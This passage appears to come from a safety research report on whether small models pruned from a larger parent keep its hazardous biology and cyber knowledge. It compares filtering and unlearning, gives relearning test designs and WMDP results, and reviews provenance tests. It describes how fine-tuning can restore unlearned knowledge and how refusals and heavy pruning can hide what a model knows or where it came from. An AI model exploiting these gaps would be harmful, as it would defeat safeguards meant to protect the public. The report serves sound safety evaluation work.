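| Gather and delete with REX | About 270 million tokens, plus RMU | Partial | Three mixtures of experts, none of them made smaller |
| Random starting weights and filtered text | Up to 40 times as many training tokens as pruning | High, unless an unfiltered teacher passes the knowledge on | Direct tests of filtering on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters |

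Filtering the parent's training data makes the most sense for a developer that is about to train a parent anyway. Filtering adds little compute and is done once, however many small models are pruned from the parent, and pruning still saves training compute on each of them. Rathi and Radford cite the *Deep Ignorance* models as ten times more robust to hostile fine-tuning than models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. A pruned child should inherit much of that resistance, since its parent had little hazardous knowledge to pass on, but this is an inference. The main drawback is that the parent lacks the knowledge too. A developer that needs it for some users could use GRAM instead, but GRAM makes the training run more complicated and has less evidence behind it.

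Unlearning the parent takes the fewest resources and is the easiest option for someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such methods can make models substantially safer but sacrifice some beneficial uses. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) were more doubtful in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's plans. They wrote that removing a dangerous capability entirely had so far proved elusive, and might impair legitimate uses too much to be practical. For pruning, the larger worry is the retraining that follows. If 250 million tokens of ordinary text can undo most of RMU's effect, a full round of retraining might undo the rest, unless the cut itself destroys the hidden knowledge. An unlearned parent is therefore safer as a teacher for a student with random starting weights, as in the experiments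 by Lee and colleagues, than as a source of weights.

REX falls between unlearning and filtering. Its deletion step survives ordinary fine-tuning better than RMU does, but it leaves much of the hazardous knowledge in the model. It also requires a mixture-of-experts parent, and many of the parents that developers prune, including Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo, have no experts.

Starting from random weights is the only option with direct evidence for the small model, because the filtering experiments tested small models trained from scratch on filtered text. It is also the most expensive option, and the cost recurs with each new model. If a developer has an unfiltered parent and plans several small models, training one filtered parent and pruning it could cost less than training each small model from scratch. For a single small model, starting from random weights would usually be cheaper than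 replacing the parent.

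## Testing a small model for what its parent knew

Llama 3.2 3B, which Meta pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, keeps most of its parent's ability to answer questions about hazardous biology. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports both models' scores before any unlearning, which is the closest thing to a direct test of a pruned model. The figures in brackets are the share of the parent's score that the smaller model keeps, after subtracting 25 points from each score to account for guessing.

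| Model | WMDP-Bio | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (parent) | 69.8% | 44.2% | 66.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (child) | 62.3% (83%) | 39.5% (76%) | 55.3% (73%) |

Meta removed 60% of the parent's parameters, but the child lost less of the parent's knowledge of hazardous biology than of its general knowledge. Zephyr 7B, a separately trained model more than twice the child's size, scored 64.5% on the same biology questions. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of about 55% for the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B, which has 15% of the parent's parameters. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts scored 60.5%.

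These results don't show that the knowledge came through the inherited weights. Meta retrained both children on up to 9 trillion tokens of public text, and its model card mentions no filter for hazardous subjects. Meta also used the outputs of two larger models as training targets. The children could have learned their biology from the text, those outputs or the parent's weights. To tell these sources apart, someone would have to retrain a pruned child on filtered text and then test it, and nobody appears to have published such a test.

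### Guessing, shortcuts and easy questions

If a developer retrains a child on filtered text and it scores 40% on WMDP-Bio, that score does not by itself show that the child kept hazardous knowledge from its parent, even though guessing would score only 25%. O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch on filtered text, and these scored 39.9% and 41.2% on the same questions without having trained on most of the hazardous text.

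Shortcuts explain much of this. O'Brien and colleagues gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models chose the right answer 50% to 55% of the time. All three got the same 405 of the 1,273 questions right this way. The two filtered models scored 49% and 57% on those 405 questions, and 35% and 34% on the other 868.

Llama 3.2 1B therefore scored no better, at 55%, than Llama 3.3 70B did without seeing the questions. The smaller model is probably worse at spotting such clues, so some of its score likely comes from real knowledge, but we can't tell how much from the score alone.

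The cybersecurity questions have a different problem, which is that some of them aren't about anything dangerous. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, researchers judged 20 of 128 sampled questions to be harmless, including one that asks which command changes a file's permissions. Using *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) as a guide, we can work out what a model with no hazardous knowledge would score if it answered every harmless question correctly and guessed the rest:

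(108 × 0.25 + 20 × 1) / 128 ≈ 37%

The 3-billion-parameter Llama scored 39.5%, only slightly more. If the model got 58% of the harmless questions right, as the paper assumes for the model it tested, the expected score would be 30%. So the best baseline for a child's score is the score of a model of the same size trained from scratch on the filtered text, since shortcuts and easy questions would raise both scores.

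A low score can also be misleading. According to the Llama 3.2 card in NVIDIA's *Model Information*, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% on MMLU before instruction training and 49.3% afterward, while its 8-billion-parameter parent rose only from 66.7% to 69.4%. With 25 points subtracted from each score for guessing, the smaller model's score was 17% of its parent's before instruction training and 55% afterward.

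Instruction training probably taught the small model how to answer exam questions, but little about the exam's 57 subjects. Part of the difference in scores may also come from Meta scoring the two versions slightly differently. Anyone who tested only the earlier version would have badly underestimated what the model knew.

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions explained the gap in scores between a filtered and an unfiltered model. They trained both on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing those with hazardous terms. Both improved by about two points on the stricter WMDP-Bio questions, so unfamiliarity didn't explain the gap. A pruned child needs the same check, because pruning may have damaged its ability to take tests.

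### Refusal and suppressed answers

A small model's refusal rate is poor evidence of what it inherited from its parent, because a model that refuses to answer may still know the answer. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this problem on WMDP's multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model assigned to the letters A, B, C and D. This method yields an answer even if the model would have written a refusal. They found that removing refusal training greatly increased the share of dangerous requests that Llama models answered, but hardly changed their WMDP scores.

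Pruning can stop a model from giving harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) describes pruning three models to disable the part that produces harmful responses. Further fine-tuning brought back some of these responses, although they were less useful than before. The paper concludes that the underlying knowledge had survived.

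Unlearning can make a model seem more convincingly ignorant. In the TRIAGE study, RMU lowered the pruned Llama's WMDP-Bio score from 62.3% to 37.2% and left its score on general questions almost unchanged. The new score is slightly below those of the two filtered models, so on a multiple-choice test the pruned model would seem never to have learned the subject. But two unlearned versions of its parent regained 27 and 30 points after fine-tuning. A tester therefore has to measure how quickly the knowledge returns during fine-tuning to tell whether it was suppressed or missing.

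### Fine-tuning tokens as a unit

A relearning test measures how much training on a removed subject a model needs before it performs like a model that was never filtered. The result is a number of tokens:

T = the smallest number of fine-tuning tokens after which L ≤ L_ref

L is the tested model's loss on new text about the subject, and L_ref is an unfiltered model's loss on the same text. The unfiltered model should have the same size and shape as the child. A 4-billion-parameter child has less capacity than its 8-billion-parameter parent, so it might never match the parent's loss, however much hazardous knowledge it had kept.

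The number is meaningful only when compared with the number for a model trained from scratch on filtered text. If that model needs 2 million tokens and the pruned child needs 200,000, the ratio is 0.1, and the child has a large head start. A ratio near 1 would mean the child has no measurable head start. Testers can use a harmless subject such as medicine, provided they filter it out of the child's retraining text but leave it in the parent's training text.

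Glarou and Jaggi used this unit in *DETER*, where they tried to make filtering harder to undo. They removed the documents with the most medical content and trained models on the remaining text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents, so the training actively suppressed medical knowledge. The table shows how many million tokens of PubMed text each model then needed to match an unfiltered model's loss. The figures in brackets compare suppression with document filtering alone.

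| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 (3.1×) |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 (4.1×) |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 (13.5×) |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 (20.4×) |

Suppression became much more effective as the models grew, while the effect of RMU hardly changed. But every model eventually caught up, and even 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text used to pretrain the largest model. On medical questions, the suppressed model's advantage over token filtering had disappeared by the end of the longest fine-tuning runs. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model only once and don't claim that the trend extends to larger models or truly hazardous subjects.

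A developer could add suppression to a child's retraining, and two experimental results make this worth trying. At 521 million parameters, the token requirement was 16.0 times that of filtering when suppression started 60% of the way through pretraining, compared with 13.5 times when it ran from the beginning. In the smallest model, suppression with the same late start also helped when none of the pretraining text was filtered, though it worked better with filtering. But a child of an unfiltered parent would switch from unfiltered to filtered text partway through training, and none of the experiments included such a switch or any pruning.

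*DETER* also describes a model that had more medical knowledge than its loss before fine-tuning suggested. Training algorithms such as Adam keep running averages of past gradients. In one version of a 224-million-parameter model, ordinary training and suppression shared these averages, and in another each had its own. Before fine-tuning, sharing the averages had raised the medical loss three times as much as keeping them separate. Yet the version with shared averages needed only 2.5 times as many tokens as a filtered model to catch up, while the version with separate averages needed 3.4 times as many. Almost all of the extra loss from sharing disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps.

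### Errors in relearning tests

Loss on medical papers also reflects their stock phrasing. As a complement, Glarou and Jaggi measured the task loss, which is based on the probability of the correct answer to a question:

task loss = −log P(correct answer | question)

Measuring task loss is useful for small models, whose accuracy may stay close to chance while they learn. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.001 to 0.01, a wrong answer may still be more likely, so accuracy may not change, but the task loss falls by 2.3.

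Accuracy can also rise when a model has recovered no knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model rewrite papers on hazardous biology to make them wrong, hoping that training on them would make their filtered models harder to tamper with. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores instead. The researchers suspect that the false text made the models better at using shortcuts in biology questions. Part of a child's gain in a relearning test may have the same cause, which is another reason to put a filtered model through the same fine-tuning for comparison.

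A small model that relearns slowly may still have its parent's knowledge, because training may first have to undo suppression, as it did in Luo and colleagues' artificial-language experiment. It would help to test at several learning rates and check the child's internal activations as well as its outputs.

### An experiment with four small models

A two-by-two experiment could separate the knowledge a small model inherits through its weights from the knowledge it learns from a teacher. Two small models would start with pruned weights from an unfiltered parent, and two more of the same shape would start with random weights. Within each pair, one model would learn from the unfiltered parent's outputs and the other from a filtered teacher's. All four would train on the same filtered text and then take the same relearning test.

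In the table, "fast" means that a model relearns the removed subject with much less training than a comparable model that never knew it.

| Pruned weights, unfiltered teacher | Pruned weights, filtered teacher | Random weights, unfiltered teacher | Random weights, filtered teacher | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | Slow | Slow | Pruning and filtered retraining removed any measurable advantage |
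| Fast | Fast | Slow | Slow | The weights carry the knowledge, and a filtered teacher doesn't remove it |
| Fast | Slow | Fast | Slow | The teacher's outputs carry the knowledge, so the developer should change the teacher |
| Fast | Fast | Fast | Slow | Either source is enough, so the developer has to deal with both |
| Fast | Slow | Slow | Slow | The sources work together, perhaps because the teacher refreshes what the weights still hold |

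Real results would be less tidy, but the token counts would show the size of each effect. Suppose the model with random weights and a filtered teacher needs 2 million training tokens. With an unfiltered teacher it needs 1 million, and with pruned weights and a filtered teacher it needs 400,000. The unfiltered teacher halves the training needed, and the inherited weights cut it to a fifth. If the two effects are independent, a model with pruned weights and an unfiltered teacher should need a tenth as much, or 200,000 tokens. A result of 50,000 would mean that each source makes the other more effective.

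Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment suggests that the pruned models would relearn faster even with a filtered teacher. But the student model in that experiment kept all its inherited weights and continued to process Korean text, so this is far from certain.

Researchers would also need a fifth model, because a pruned model inherits harmless knowledge that helps it learn hazardous biology. In the French experiment, a model trained only on English learned French much faster than one with random weights. The fifth model would be pruned from a filtered parent and retrained with the filtered teacher. If it learned hazardous biology as fast as a model pruned from the unfiltered parent and retrained with the same teacher, general knowledge would explain the head start. If it learned much more slowly, the likely cause of the head start would be the hazardous text in the unfiltered parent's training.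 A sixth model, pruned from the unfiltered parent and retrained on unfiltered text, would supply the target loss for the test.

The models may also differ in general ability. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, a model trained from random weights needed about five times as much training text to catch up with a width-pruned child. Researchers could compare the models after equal amounts of training, then again once the randomly initialized models had matched the pruned child's loss on ordinary text. Testing at several points would also show how quickly any inherited advantage fades.

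O'Brien and colleagues have released most of what researchers would need, including unfiltered and filtered models with the same 6.9-billion-parameter design. If each child has half as many parameters and trains on 50 billion tokens, all six models together would need about 7,000 hours on H100 chips, or 45% of the compute for one *Deep Ignorance* run. This estimate assumes that training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token and that running a teacher takes two. Training the two models that start from random weights on five times as many tokens would raise the total to about 16,500 hours, slightly more than one *Deep Ignorance* run. The relearning tests would add comparatively little compute.

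### What model cards disclose about ancestry

Running these comparisons on a released model requires knowing its parent, which model cards don't always name. The Llama 3.2 card on NVIDIA's site mentions the pruning and names both teachers, but not the model Meta pruned. It lists both "Data Collection Method" and "Labeling Method" as "Unknown".

Meta named Llama 3.1 8B as the parent of Llama 3.2 1B in its announcement. In the same announcement, Meta described pruning and quantizing Llama 3.2 1B to make Llama Guard 3 1B, which screens prompts and answers for harmful content. This shrank the model from 2,858 to 438 megabytes. Some of Llama Guard 3 1B's weights may therefore descend from Llama 3.1 8B through two rounds of pruning, so someone investigating its training data would have to trace all three models.

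A useful model card would list the parent, which supplied the starting weights, separately from any teachers. Llama 3.2, for example, had one parent and two teachers. The card would also give the number of tokens each ancestor trained on and specify whether a filter for hazardous subjects applied to all of that training data or only to the last stage.

### Statistical tests for shared weights

When a developer doesn't disclose the parent, outsiders can sometimes identify it from the weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) measures how unlikely the similarity between two models would be if their random starting weights had been independent. In the simplest version, a tester shuffles the neurons within one model's layers to make copies, and compares each copy with the other model. Because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, each copy was as likely to come out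 of training as the original. If the original pair is more similar than all of 99 shuffled pairs, the p-value is 1/100. The p-value is valid whatever text the models trained on, so two unrelated models that used the same web pages shouldn't look like parent and child.

The simple version of the test doesn't work after pruning, because pruning changes a model's shape. The paper also offers a version that matches the models' internal activations and works across different architectures. It can identify which parts two models share, so it would be useful for a child that kept only some of its parent's layers. This version gives no exact p-value, but it reliably separated related models from unrelated ones in experiments.

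Heavy pruning can still hide a model's origins. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) reports that the accuracy of its test fell sharply as the pruning ratio rose, though it fell less for classification models. Many released child models have less than half of their parent's parameters and were trained on billions of new tokens after pruning, so a negative result from such a test would be weak evidence that two models are unrelated.

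Other methods need only a model's outputs. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) describes giving two models the same prompts and counting how often they produce the same next token. It then compares that rate with the rates for unrelated models of a similar kind. Suppose a small model agrees with its suspected parent on 62% of 1,000 prompts, while the closest unrelated model agrees with the parent on 50%. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives:

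z = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(2 × 0.56 × 0.44 / 1,000) ≈ 5.4

Here 0.56 is the average of the two rates and 0.44 is 1 minus that average. A z-score of 5.4 would be extremely unlikely if the true rates were equal. But distillation also trains a model to agree with its teacher, so a student with random starting weights could get a high score too. This test therefore can't distinguish hazardous knowledge passed on through inherited weights from hazardous knowledge learned through distillation.

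*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses the order of the parent's training data instead. Models tend to remember recent text better than older text, so if a small model gives higher probabilities to documents that the parent trained on later, that is evidence of a connection. The test gives exact p-values, but it requires either a lot of generated text or training extra models for comparison. The parent's developer also has to disclose at least part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles. Long retraining could weaken the signal, since Banaei and colleagues found that most of a single document's effect faded within tens of billions of tokens.

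All of these tests require a suspected parent, and those that compare weights also require the parent's weights. If a company prunes a private model and releases only the child, outsiders can't compare the two models' weights. They would have to rely on the company to say where the child came from and what data the parent was trained on.
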